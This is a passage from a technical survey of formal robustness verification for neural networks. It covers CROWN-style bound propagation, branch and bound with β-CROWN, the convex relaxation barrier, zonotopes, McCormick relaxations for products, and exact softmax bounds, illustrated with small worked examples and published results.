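Let z be the value before the ReLU, r the value after it, and l < 0 < u the limits on z. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of the ReLU between these limits is a triangle with three sides:

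> r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

CROWN keeps the upper side and replaces the two lower ones with the single bound r ≥ αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Stable neurons need no relaxation, because they compute either r = z or r = 0 exactly.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN and also gave bounding lines for smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. CROWN used a fixed rule to choose the slopes of each neuron's lines from the bounds on its input. It could certify a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core.

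### The backward pass

To find a lower limit on an output f, CROWN starts at the end of the network and works back:

1. Write f as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each ReLU output with one of its lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line, and if it is negative, use the upper line. The result is never greater than f.
3. Substitute the linear layer that feeds those ReLUs, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
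4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

This gives f(x) ≥ a·x + c for every x in the input set. If each input can move by at most ε from x̂, the smallest value of the right-hand side is

> a·x̂ + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

so the last step needs no solver either. An upper limit works the same way with the two lines exchanged.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. The upper lines are p ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and q ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding them cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 4, but it doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5.

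In deeper networks, the method needs l and u for every hidden neuron before it can draw the lines. It gets them by treating each neuron in turn as the output and running a backward pass from it. The total time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*).

### Choosing the slopes

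Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a true bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. Another property of the example, y − x₁ ≥ −0.1, is true because the left side equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is never negative. With slope 0 for both neurons, the backward pass gives y − x₁ ≥ −x₁, and with slope 1 it gives y − x₁ ≥ x₁. Both bounds can be as low as −1, so neither proves the property. With slope ½, the terms cancel and the bound is 0, which proves it.

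*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced α-CROWN, which makes the slopes adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent, the kind of procedure used to train networks. The bound is valid whenever the verifier stops adjusting them, so poor optimisation makes the bound looser but not unsound.

A linear-programming solver can also compute the best bound that all the triangles together allow. With the same limits on the hidden neurons, α-CROWN with the best slopes gives the same bound. But α-CROWN can also adjust the slopes it uses to compute those limits. Tighter limits make smaller triangles, so α-CROWN can produce a better bound than a linear program that keeps the limits fixed.

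### Carrying the splits without a linear program

If the bound is still too loose, the verifier splits on an unstable neuron and computes new bounds for each case. Splitting until every case is settled is called branch and bound. To prove y ≤ 2.5, suppose the verifier first splits on p. If p is off, then y = q, which is at most 2. If p is on, the bound can still reach 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier splits on q as well. Then y = 2x₁ if q is on, and y = x₁ + x₂ if q is off. In all three cases y is at most 2, which proves the property.

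Splitting doesn't always help plain CROWN, because it has no way to use the condition that defines a case. Consider y − x₁ ≥ −0.1 again, this time with the slopes fixed at 0 or 1. Splitting on both neurons makes y − x₁ exactly linear in each of the four cases:

| | q on | q off |
|---|---|---|
| p on | x₁ | x₂ |
| p off | −x₂ | −x₁ |

Each of these expressions is nonnegative within its own case. But plain CROWN minimises over the whole square, where each has a minimum of −1. The property is therefore still unproved, even though no neurons remain to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out this incompleteness, and their verifier called a linear-programming solver when it had to check whether a case was possible.

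Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for the solver. When the backward pass reaches a neuron that a split has fixed as on, so that z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from the lower bound, where β can be any nonnegative number. This can only lower the bound within the case, so the bound remains valid. For a neuron fixed as off, the pass adds βz instead. In the case where both neurons are on, this gives

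> y − x₁ ≥ x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

and β₁ = β₂ = ½ makes the right side zero, as required. The verifier adjusts β by gradient ascent together with α.

The same technique detects impossible cases. Suppose the splits require x₁ ≥ 2, which no input in the square satisfies. Subtracting β(x₁ − 2) then raises the bound by at least β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound has no upper limit, and the verifier can discard the case. Wang and colleagues prove that their method, combined with branch and bound, is complete.

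Its main practical advantage is speed. Linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on a GPU, whereas the backward passes for many cases can be combined into one large batch of matrix multiplications. On the smallest of three image classifiers, an older verifier based on linear programming examined an average of 1,021 cases per question and took 2,368 seconds, while β-CROWN examined 208,018 cases and took 118 seconds. The older verifier therefore examined roughly 0.4 cases per second and β-CROWN roughly 1,760, though the older verifier's figures came from its developers and the hardware differed.

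The order of the splits also affects the number of cases and the running time. A simple rule scores each neuron by a quick estimate of how much splitting on it would tighten the bound. A more careful rule computes actual bounds for the best few candidates before choosing one. On the same classifier, the careful rule reduced β-CROWN's average from 509,609 cases to 208,018 and roughly halved its time. *Learning to Split* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose which neuron to split on.

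### The convex relaxation barrier

Before β-CROWN, many researchers hoped that better bounds would make most splits unnecessary, but Salman and colleagues showed that methods that relax each neuron separately can improve their bounds only up to a limit. CROWN and many similar methods approximate the same linear program that contains every triangle, so none of them can give a better bound than its exact solution. They also proved that a popular alternative, based on the dual of the original problem, has the same limit.

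In the small network, the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, p = q = 1.5 gives y = 3, although the network actually outputs 2 for that input. No choice of slopes can rule this point out, because it satisfies every neuron's triangle constraints.

To measure how much this matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years. One of their networks, trained on adversarial examples, classified handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. At ε = 0.1, it misclassified 15.86% of the test images, with or without an attack. An exact solver with a one-hour limit proved that the true figure was at most 34.37%, while the best linear relaxation could only prove a bound of 61.59%. So for at least 27% of the images, the network was robust but no method under the barrier could prove it.

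The gap was much smaller for networks trained with the relaxation in the objective. For one such network with the same layers, the exact figure was 14.45% and the relaxation proved 17.24%. A developer who can retrain the model may therefore not need to get past the barrier, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't retrain it.

### Getting past it

Case splits get past the barrier by replacing a triangle with two exact lines. A tighter relaxation can also get past it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but uses the neuron's separate inputs as well as their weighted sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so p ≤ 1 + x₂ and, likewise, q ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, the exact maximum, without any splits.

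A neuron may have far too many such inequalities to list. A neuron with two inputs has at most two upper inequalities, but one with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found a way to check a candidate solution against all of them in time proportional to the number of inputs, and to return a violated inequality if there is one. The verifier can then add inequalities only as needed.

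An inequality added in this way is called a cutting plane, or cut. It holds for everything the real network can do but removes some of the false points that the relaxation allows. A cut can also link several neurons, as p + q ≤ 2 does in the example. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. BICCOS derives its cuts from implications found during case splits, much as an SMT solver learns conflicts. If the search shows that neuron 3 can't be on while neuron 7 is off, then s₃ ≤ s₇, where s is 1 for on and 0 for off. The verifier can add this linear inequality to the relaxation to tighten the bounds before splitting further.

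Multi-neuron relaxations, such as those in kPoly and PRIMA, constrain the joint outputs of small groups of neurons. Wang and colleagues compared them with β-CROWN on 1,000 images per network. The table shows their results and the average time per image for two fully connected digit classifiers. OptC2V is the linear-programming version of the method by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues.

| Method | 5 × 100 neurons: proved robust | Time | 8 × 200 neurons: proved robust | Time |
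|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 16.0% | 0.7 s | 25.9% | 5.6 s |
| OptC2V | 42.9% | 137 s | 52.8% | 3,451 s |
| kPoly | 44.1% | 307 s | 50.6% | 464 s |
| PRIMA | 51.0% | 159 s | 62.4% | 395 s |
| β-CROWN with splits | 69.9% | 102 s | 73.5% | 95 s |
| Highest possible, given the attacks that succeeded | 84.2% | | 91.1% | |

The tighter relaxations verify two to three times as many images as CROWN, but they take from about 70 to more than 600 times as long. β-CROWN verifies more images than they do, in less time, by combining case splits with the ordinary triangle relaxation. The comparison is imperfect because the tools ran on different hardware, and on these small networks β-CROWN spent up to 80% of its time budget computing some of the limits on hidden neurons with an exact solver.

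Semidefinite programming can account for interactions between all the neurons in a layer, but it takes even more computation. Wang and colleagues report that one such verifier needed two to three hours on a GPU for a single property. On seven networks, it proved fewer images robust than β-CROWN did and took about a thousand times as long.

### The same function, made harder to verify

All these methods depend heavily on how many neurons are unstable. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) suggests that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, of which 100 are unstable, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 that are all unstable. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) reports averages within one experiment that range from 17 to 406 unstable neurons out of 2,068, depending on the settings. In theory, 17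 unstable neurons allow about 130,000 on-off patterns, and 406 allow about 10¹²².

ReluSplitter raises the count without changing what the network computes. A simple identity shows how this is possible. Suppose that a neuron's input z always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is then always on and outputs z, so a verifier can treat it exactly. But it is also true that

> z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

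and both of the new neurons are unstable. With slope ½, the backward pass now gives an upper bound of z + 0.5 where it previously had z. The verifier also has two more neurons to split on.

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University proposed using the tool to create competition benchmarks, because many existing ones had become too easy or too hard. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes how they applied it to ACAS Xu and three sets of image classifiers, and gave verifiers three times as long for the rewritten versions. The rewriting adds some neurons, but it mainly changes how many are unstable. Simplifying a graph before verification may therefore be worth the effort.

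### How much memory the coefficients need

Even without any splits, bound propagation can run out of memory on a network whose weights fit easily. In a language model that processes 2,048 tokens and represents each one with 4,096 numbers, one layer has 2,048 × 4,096 = 2²³ activations, or about 8.4 million. To bound all of them in terms of the activations in an earlier layer of the same size, the backward pass needs a matrix with 2²³ rows and 2²³ columns. Its 2⁴⁶ entries take up about 281 terabytes as 32-bit numbers, about four million times as much as the 64 MiB needed for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix.

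The backward pass needs only one row of the matrix for each value it bounds, so a property of a single output needs one row of 2²³ entries, or 32 MiB. The final step therefore takes little memory when the network has few outputs. Hidden neurons can require many more rows, because CROWN needs bounds on every neuron that might be unstable before it can construct its linear relaxations.

Sparsity reduces the memory needed for some parts of a language model. These parts process each token separately, so the coefficients that link one token to another are all zero. That leaves 2,048 blocks of 4,096 × 4,096, or 128 GiB in total. If that part of the model is purely linear, the blocks are identical and the verifier needs to store only one. ReLUs usually make the blocks different, because a neuron can have different bounds for different tokens. Attention mixes the tokens, so the coefficients between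 them are no longer zero.

A verifier can also compute the rows in groups. A thousand dense rows take about 34 GB, which fits on a large GPU, but covering the whole layer then takes about 8,400 passes. Plain intervals need no coefficient matrix, but they give the loose bounds that CROWN was designed to avoid.

### Spreading the work over two GPUs

Developers train large models by dividing them among many GPUs, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for doing this to the library behind α,β-CROWN. All their experiments used two GPUs with 48 GB of memory each.

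Tensor parallelism divides the weights and coefficient matrices among GPUs, and each GPU does part of the arithmetic. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, using two GPUs instead of one reduced peak memory from 26,826 MB to 13,513 MB per GPU. In deeper networks, computing tight limits for neurons inside the divided layers would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step, so the implementation used plain intervals for those neurons.

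The bounds remained sound but became much looser with more layers. For a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, they matched the single-GPU bounds to about seven decimal places. With four layers they were off by up to 5.64. With six layers they were off by up to 792, and bounds that loose are very unlikely to prove anything about a classifier.

The second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights among the GPUs. They assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before computing that layer and discard it immediately afterwards. Each GPU does the same arithmetic as before, and the bounds were identical to the last bit in all eight tests. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on networks with layers of 4,096 or 8,192 neurons.

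Dividing the weights may not account for all of that saving. The researchers' estimate predicted a saving of only 12% to 21% for the four-layer networks, and they attribute the rest to overheads that their method happens to avoid. Each additional GPU would also save less memory than the last, because every GPU still holds complete coefficient matrices. By the same estimate, each GPU would still need 40% to 63% of the single-GPU peak even if the number of GPUs were unlimited.

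Dividing the weights between two GPUs no longer saved memory once the verifier began splitting into cases. The six-layer digit classifier has only about 1.5 MB of weights, but its α slopes took up about 1.5 GB because the verifier stores separate slopes for each neuron, each value it is bounding and each case in the batch. With 4,096 cases per batch, peak memory was 1,537 MB on one GPU and 1,541 MB on each of two. A larger image classifier, with 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes, showed the same pattern.

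Wang and colleagues had already reduced the number of slopes in β-CROWN by sharing them among neurons in the same layer. With sharing, the number grows in proportion to the network's width instead of the square of the width, but it still grows with the square of the depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name dividing the slopes among GPUs as the next step, but they have not yet tried it. They also did not try giving each GPU different cases, which could speed up the search but would not reduce the memory that each case needs.

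## Parallel branches and what is lost where they meet

Two branches that start from the same value are correlated. For example, the branches of y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can't both output 1 for the same x. A verifier that bounds each branch separately and then adds the bounds loses this information at the merge. This loss is called the dependency problem.

### The two-branch network with intervals and lines

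On [−1, 1], each branch lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic puts y in [0, 2] and can't prove y ≤ 1.2. CROWN's linear bounds prove it without a split. Both neurons have limits −1 and 1, so their upper lines are

> ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2  and  ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds them, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum.

The lower bound depends on the slopes. With slope α₁ on the left and α₂ on the right, the two lower lines add up to

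> y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)x

If the slopes are equal, the right side is zero, which is the true minimum. With slopes 1 and 0, the bound is y ≥ x, which can be as low as −1 and is then worse than the interval bound of 0.

Such a mismatch can easily happen. CROWN's usual rule sets the slope to 1 if a neuron's upper limit is further from zero than its lower limit, and to 0 otherwise. On [−1, 1] the rule gives both neurons slope 0. If the input set grows to [−1, 1.1], the left neuron gets slope 1 and the right neuron keeps slope 0, so the lower bound drops from 0 to −1 although the true minimum is still 0. α-CROWN can correct this by adjusting the slopes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) mentions another option, using slope 0 everywhere, which can make the linear bounds provably tighter than interval bounds.

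### Passing bounds back through a graph

Early tools for linear bounds handled networks that were simple chains. Researchers then extended them to residual networks, recurrent networks and transformers, writing new code by hand for each. Xu and colleagues replaced this work with auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built. It accepts any graph without cycles, provided that it has a bounding rule for each operation. The backward pass works like this:

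1. Give the output node coefficient 1 and every other node coefficient 0.
2. For each node, count the nodes that read its value and that the output depends on.
3. Take a node whose count is zero and, as in CROWN, replace its term in the bound with a linear function of the nodes it reads.
4. Add the new coefficients to those that the earlier nodes already have, and reduce the count of each of these nodes by one.
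5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only inputs have coefficients, then find the worst value over the input set.

In the two-branch network, the coefficient of x is ½ in the left ReLU's upper line and −½ in the right one's. When the tool adds the lines, the x terms cancel and the two constants of ½ add up to the bound of 1. If it took the worst case of each branch before adding, it would get 1 from each, for a total of 2, which is the interval answer.

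The counts matter when a ReLU feeds more than one path. Suppose h = ReLU(x) goes straight to a merge and also reaches it through a branch that multiplies it by −0.9. The output is then 0.1h, which lies between 0 and 0.1 for x in [−1, 1]. The direct link gives h a coefficient of 1, but the tool can't process h while its count is still one. It first processes the other branch, which lowers the coefficient to 0.1, and then replaces h with its upper line, which gives a bound of 0.1. If the tool replaced h separately on each path, it would use the upper line on the direct link and the lower line on the branch. With slope 0 for the lower line, the bound would be 1, ten times too high.

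This cancellation requires the paths to share a node. If a network computes ReLU(x) in two separate neurons and subtracts one from the other, the output is always zero, but the tool relaxes each neuron separately. Even with the best slope, the upper bound is ½. Merging duplicate neurons before verification removes this error.

As in a chain, the tool must also bound every neuron that might be unstable, and a separate backward pass for each one is slow. Xu and colleagues compare how much computation the alternatives take, using one run of the network as the unit. Computing intervals takes about one run. A backward pass takes roughly one run for each value it bounds, and a forward pass, which expresses every value as linear functions of the inputs, takes roughly one run for each input that varies.

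For an image classifier with ten classes, 3,072 varying inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, bounding the outputs backward takes about ten runs, and bounding all the hidden neurons backward takes about 10,000. A common compromise is to use intervals for the hidden neurons and a backward pass for the outputs. This gives looser bounds, which can become useless in deep networks, as they did in the two-GPU experiments of Vorobyov and Ilyushin.

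### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps track of correlations by writing each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of symbols, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Different values can share symbols. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) gives an example with two inputs that each lie in [0, 2]:

> x₁ = 1 − ½ε₁ − ½ε₃  and  x₂ = 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂

The symbol ε₁ appears in x₁ and x₂ with opposite signs, so it cancels in their sum. The sum therefore lies in [1, 3], whereas interval arithmetic gives [0, 4].

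Linear layers only combine the coefficients, so they introduce no error. An unstable ReLU needs a new symbol for its relaxation error. The standard method encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines, which for limits of −1 and 1 are z/2 and z/2 + ½. With x = ε₁, the two branches become

> ReLU(x) = ¼ + ½ε₁ + ¼ε₂  and  ReLU(−x) = ¼ − ½ε₁ + ¼ε₃

and their sum is ½ + ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃, which lies in [0, 1]. Both limits are exact, with no slopes to choose. On the wider set [−1, 1.1], the lower limit is about −0.05, much better than the −1 from CROWN's usual rule.

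A zonotope can give exact limits on y and still describe the network inexactly. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines an operation that fixes some of the symbols and lets the rest vary. In the example, fixing ε₁ = 0 means x = 0, where the network outputs 0, but the zonotope still allows any y in [0, 1]. Any later layer that combines y with x inherits this error.

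The table compares the methods on three small graphs with x in [−1, 1]. The last graph is a residual block whose output is the smaller of x and 0.

| Method | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | h − 0.9h, with h = ReLU(x) | x − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−0.9, 1] | [−2, 1] |
| Linear bounds, forward, slope 0 | [0, 1] | [−0.9, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds, backward, slope 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.1] | [−1, 1] |
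| Linear bounds, backward, best slopes | [0, 1] | [0, 0.1] | [−1, 0] |
| Zonotope | [0, 1] | [−0.05, 0.1] | [−1, 0.5] |
| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 0.1] | [−1, 0] |

Forward linear bounds are loose on the middle graph because they store one lower and one upper line for h, and the subtraction treats the two lines as independent. The zonotope is tighter because h's error symbol appears on both paths and mostly cancels.

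However, each unstable neuron adds a symbol, so values in later layers have more and more coefficients. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), tools occasionally remove symbols to limit their number. *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019) uses hybrid zonotopes, which keep shared symbols for some of the uncertainty and give each value an independent interval for the rest.

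### How the cost grows with branches

Suppose that a network has k parallel branches, each with m layers of w neurons. A backward pass from a neuron inside a branch needs to cover only that branch, and on average about half of its layers. There are kmw neurons, and each layer has w² weights, so computing limits for all of them takes time proportional to

> k · m² · w³

Doubling the number of branches therefore doubles the time, while doubling their length quadruples it. If the same layers formed a single chain, the factor of k in the time would become k², so parallel branches take less time to bound than a chain of the same size. This advantage ends at the merge, because a backward pass from any later neuron has to cover every branch.

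The number of case splits can grow much faster. If each of three branches needs 100 cases, the whole network may need up to a million, because any case of one branch can occur with any case of the others. Handling the branches separately takes only 300 cases but brings back the dependency problem. Correlation between branches can reduce the number of cases, as in the two-branch network, where splitting on one neuron settled the other.

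### Residual, dense and multi-path networks

The small graphs show that a link can make bounds looser or leave them exact, depending on the method and the weights. Published results on full-sized networks don't settle whether such links usually help or hurt.

Xu and colleagues trained four kinds of image classifier, with the bounds included in the training objective. The first was a seven-layer convolutional network with no branches. WideResNet has residual blocks, and ResNeXt has residual blocks that each contain several parallel paths. In DenseNet, layers read the concatenated outputs of earlier layers. The verified error is the percentage of test images for which the bounds failed to prove a correct classification. The gap is the verified error minus the percentage of images misclassified under an actual attack, so loose bounds could account for at most that much of the verified error.

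| Network | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255: verified error | Gap | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255: verified error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No branches | 66.62% | 2.31 | 87.31% | 6.35 |
| DenseNet | 67.57% | 2.48 | 85.44% | 4.92 |
| WideResNet | 67.77% | 3.35 | 84.14% | 4.66 |
| ResNeXt | 68.25% | 4.09 | 86.95% | 7.15 |

On CIFAR-10, the network without branches has the smallest gap, but on Tiny ImageNet, DenseNet and WideResNet both have smaller gaps. The networks also differ in size and depth, and training pushes each one towards weights that suit the bounds. A fair test would add or remove links in a network while keeping everything else the same.

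The extra training time is clearer. On CIFAR-10, training with these bounds took 2.8 times as long as ordinary training for the network without branches, and 3.8 to 4.1 times as long for the other three.

Verifiers can also handle some residual networks that were not trained with these bounds. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of residual networks at VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN resolved 160 of 200 properties, proving 127 and finding counterexamples to 33. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, which never splits, also found 33 counterexamples but proved nothing. The residual links may not be the reason, since SuperSimple also proved none of the 60 properties in a benchmark of difficult convolutional networks that have no such links.

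Attention heads are also parallel branches. Xu and colleagues tried to verify that a small transformer that classifies sentences as positive or negative stays correct when synonyms replace some of the words. After ordinary training, the model classified 82.0% of the original sentences correctly. With one word allowed to change, interval bounds verified 0.6% of the sentences, while forward and backward linear bounds together verified 65.0%. With six words allowed to change, the linear bounds verified 38.7%.

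The merges explain only part of this large difference, because intervals also lose precision inside every layer. Linear bounds can also perform poorly. On a recurrent network after ordinary training, they verified none of the sentences, even when only one word could change.

### Ensembles

The dependency problem also affects an ensemble that averages the scores of several classifiers. Take two classifiers with two classes each, and let the margin be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. Suppose the margins are

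> m₁ = 0.2 + x  and  m₂ = 0.2 − x,  for x in [−0.5, 0.5].

Each margin can fall to −0.3, so each classifier is wrong on some inputs. They are wrong on different inputs, though, and the average margin is always 0.2, so the ensemble is always right. A verifier that bounds the classifiers separately gets a lower bound of −0.3 on the average, so it can't prove the ensemble is right. If it treats the ensemble as a single graph instead, it can cancel the x terms and get a bound of 0.2.

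If every member is correct on the whole input set, separate proofs are enough, because an average of positive margins is positive. It therefore makes sense to check the members one at a time first and analyse the whole ensemble only if some fail. For a majority vote, the verifier instead has to find out whether a majority can be wrong on the same input.

### Branches that meet at a maximum

Two-level lattice networks are built so that their parallel structure makes verification easier. The first layer computes N linear functions of the input. Each of M parallel branches selects some of these functions and outputs the smallest, and the merge outputs the largest of the branch results:

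> y = max over branches j of ( min over the functions i selected by j of ℓᵢ(x) )

The two-branch network can take this form because |x| is the larger of x and −x. Any other ReLU network can also take this form, though it may need many more neurons.

To prove an upper limit y ≤ b, a verifier can check the branches one at a time without losing precision. The maximum exceeds b exactly when at least one branch exceeds b, and a branch exceeds b exactly when all its selected functions do. Checking each branch is therefore a small linear problem. For y ≤ 1.2 in the two-branch network, the verifier checks that neither x nor −x can exceed 1.2 on [−1, 1].

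A lower limit y ≥ a is harder to verify, because it is violated only when every branch is below a for the same x. If each of the M branches selects two functions, there are 2ᴹ ways to choose one from each. But the boundaries ℓᵢ(x) = a divide the input space into a limited number of regions, and the verifier can check those instead. With two inputs and 64 functions, there are at most 2,081 regions, compared with 2⁶⁴ choices for 64 branches. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the time to verify a lattice network grows polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else, including the number of inputs, stays fixed.

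Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021) turned these ideas into an even faster tool, *Fast BATLLNN*, but it handles only lattice networks and separate limits on each output. They tested it on 240 networks with two inputs, N = M between 8 and 64, and between 256 and 16,384 neurons. They gave the general verifiers these networks in the stacked, fully connected form that the contest also uses. In a layer of 64 stacked branches of equal width, more than 98% of the weights are zero.

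With a limit of 300 seconds per question, the results were:

| Tool | Questions answered, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 |
| nnenum | 193 |
| PeregriNN | 186 |
| α,β-CROWN | 153 |

Fast BATLLNN needed 17 seconds for the whole set on four processor cores. On average it was 960 times as fast as nnenum and 1,800 times as fast as α,β-CROWN. Its advantage over current tools is probably smaller, because the general verifiers are 2021 versions and Ferlez and colleagues describe a test machine with no GPU, which α,β-CROWN was designed to use. Most of the answers were probably counterexamples rather than proofs. The random procedure that generated the properties puts about half the limits inside the network's output range, which makes those properties false, and about half of the remaining properties are false too.

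In a separate test with 64 functions and 64 branches, Fast BATLLNN solved every problem for networks with up to 30 inputs. The theoretical limit on its running time is far higher for 30 inputs than for two, but the actual times grew slowly. The researchers suspect this is because of how they generated the random networks, so trained networks with many inputs might take much longer.

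## Gates, attention and expert routing

Adding the outputs of two branches is a linear operation, so CROWN's linear bounds pass through it without new error. A gate either multiplies one computed value by another or uses a computed value to choose which part of the network runs. Neither operation is linear, and the choice can make the output discontinuous.

### Products of two computed values

A gated linear unit multiplies a gate from one branch by a value from another. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time, uses similar gates to control how much of its memory it keeps. Attention also multiplies computed values. The network computes two lists of numbers for each word, a query and a key. It scores a pair of words by multiplying each entry of one word's query by the matching entry of the other's key and adding the products.

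Suppose that a gate g lies in [a, b] and a value v lies in [c, d]. Neither g − a nor v − c can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (g − a)(v − c) ≥ 0 gives a lower bound on gv that is linear in g and v. The other pairs of limits give three more bounds in the same way:

> gv ≥ a·v + c·g − a·c
>
> gv ≥ b·v + d·g − b·d
>
> gv ≤ b·v + c·g − b·c
>
> gv ≤ a·v + d·g − a·d

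These four inequalities are the McCormick relaxation. Together they describe the smallest convex region that contains the product between those limits.

In the product y = x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the gate x opens as the value 1 − x shrinks. The true maximum of y is 0.25, at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic allows both factors to be 1 at once, so it gives y ≤ 1. The two upper McCormick bounds are y ≤ 1 − x and y ≤ x, which together give y ≤ 0.5.

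Now split at x = 0.5. In the lower half, the gate lies in [0, 0.5] and the value in [0.5, 1], so the first upper bound becomes

> y ≤ 0.5(1 − x) + 0.5x − 0.25 = 0.25

The upper half gives the same limit by symmetry, so a single split is enough to find the true maximum. Interval bounds improve much more slowly and would need 50 equal pieces just to prove y ≤ 0.26. The McCormick error is at most a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so halving both ranges divides its maximum by four but only halves the interval error.

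Bound propagation is further limited because a backward pass replaces each product with a single linear expression, so it can't use both upper bounds at once. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, show that an earlier transformer verifier always uses the same one. In the example, either bound alone lets y reach 1, which is no better than intervals.

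Their solution uses the fact that the smaller of two bounds U₁ and U₂ equals U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, of slope α, gives

> (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂

which is a valid upper bound for any α between 0 and 1. With α = ½, the example gives y ≤ 0.5 from a single linear expression. The verifier can then tune α by gradient methods, as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

Liu and colleagues tested this on ten text classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative. For each classifier, they searched for the largest change to one word's vector that provably leaves the answer unchanged. With one layer, the tuned bounds did about as well as the earlier method. With six layers, the tuned bounds verified changes up to 3.6 times as large, which suggests that errors in the products compound with depth.

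With 2,048 tokens and queries of 64 entries, a single attention head computes about 268 million products if every token attends to every other. The errors in these products add up within each score. If the limits on every query and key entry are 0.2 apart, each product can be off by 0.01 and the sum of 64 products by 0.64. Dividing the score by √64 = 8 leaves an error of 0.08, enough to change the ratio between two attention weights by about 8%.

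### Softmax

Softmax computes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. A verifier can relax the exponentials and the division separately, but each relaxation adds error. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead derived curved bounds on the whole function that are tighter than earlier linear ones.

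More recently, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved the problem exactly for a verifier that knows only separate limits on each score. What the verifier usually needs is a bound on a weighted average of some values, with the softmax weights. Take three words with the values 0, 1 and 2, and let each score lie anywhere in [0, 1]. Raising a word's score pulls the average towards that word's value. The lowest average therefore has the highest possible scores on the words with low values and the lowest possible scores on the rest. The only open question is where to put the cut-off, so the verifier sorts the values and tries every position:

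| Words with score 1 (the others have score 0) | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Value 0 | 0.636 |
| Values 0 and 1 | 0.733 |
| All three | 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.636, whereas bounding each of the three weights separately would give a lower bound of only 0.466. For K words, there are K + 1 cut-offs to try, compared with 2ᴷ combinations of high and low scores.

Even this exact answer can be too loose for the whole network, because the scores may be correlated. For example, if all three scores start out equal and a change to the input raises them by the same amount, the average stays at 1, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The separate limits still allow an average of 0.636. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no sound method can give a tighter bound from the values and separate score limits alone. As with the convex relaxation barrier, a tighter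 bound has to use information about how the quantities vary together.

In their experiments on synthetic attention problems, the exact method certified 18% of cases with four tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. Looser bounds account for only about a quarter of the drop in the proved margin between four and 128 tokens. The average distance between the best attack and the proved bound grew from 0.46 to 0.54, while the margin that remained after the attack fell from about 0.25 to 0.01. The longer problems were therefore much closer to failing, regardless of how tight the bounds were.

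The same decline did not appear with real images. The researchers trained small attention models to tell handwritten zeros from ones, cutting each image into patches that serve as tokens. At ε = 0.03, replacing CROWN's softmax relaxation with the exact bound raised the share of correctly classified images that were certified from 20.3% to 77.8% with 16 patches, and from 46.5% to 92.5% with 49 patches. With all ten digits and 16 patches, the exact bound certified only 1.2% at the same ε.

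On one small attention block, the method certified 62.5% of the cases in well under a second each, while branch and bound certified 50% with up to ten minutes per case.

### Normalisation

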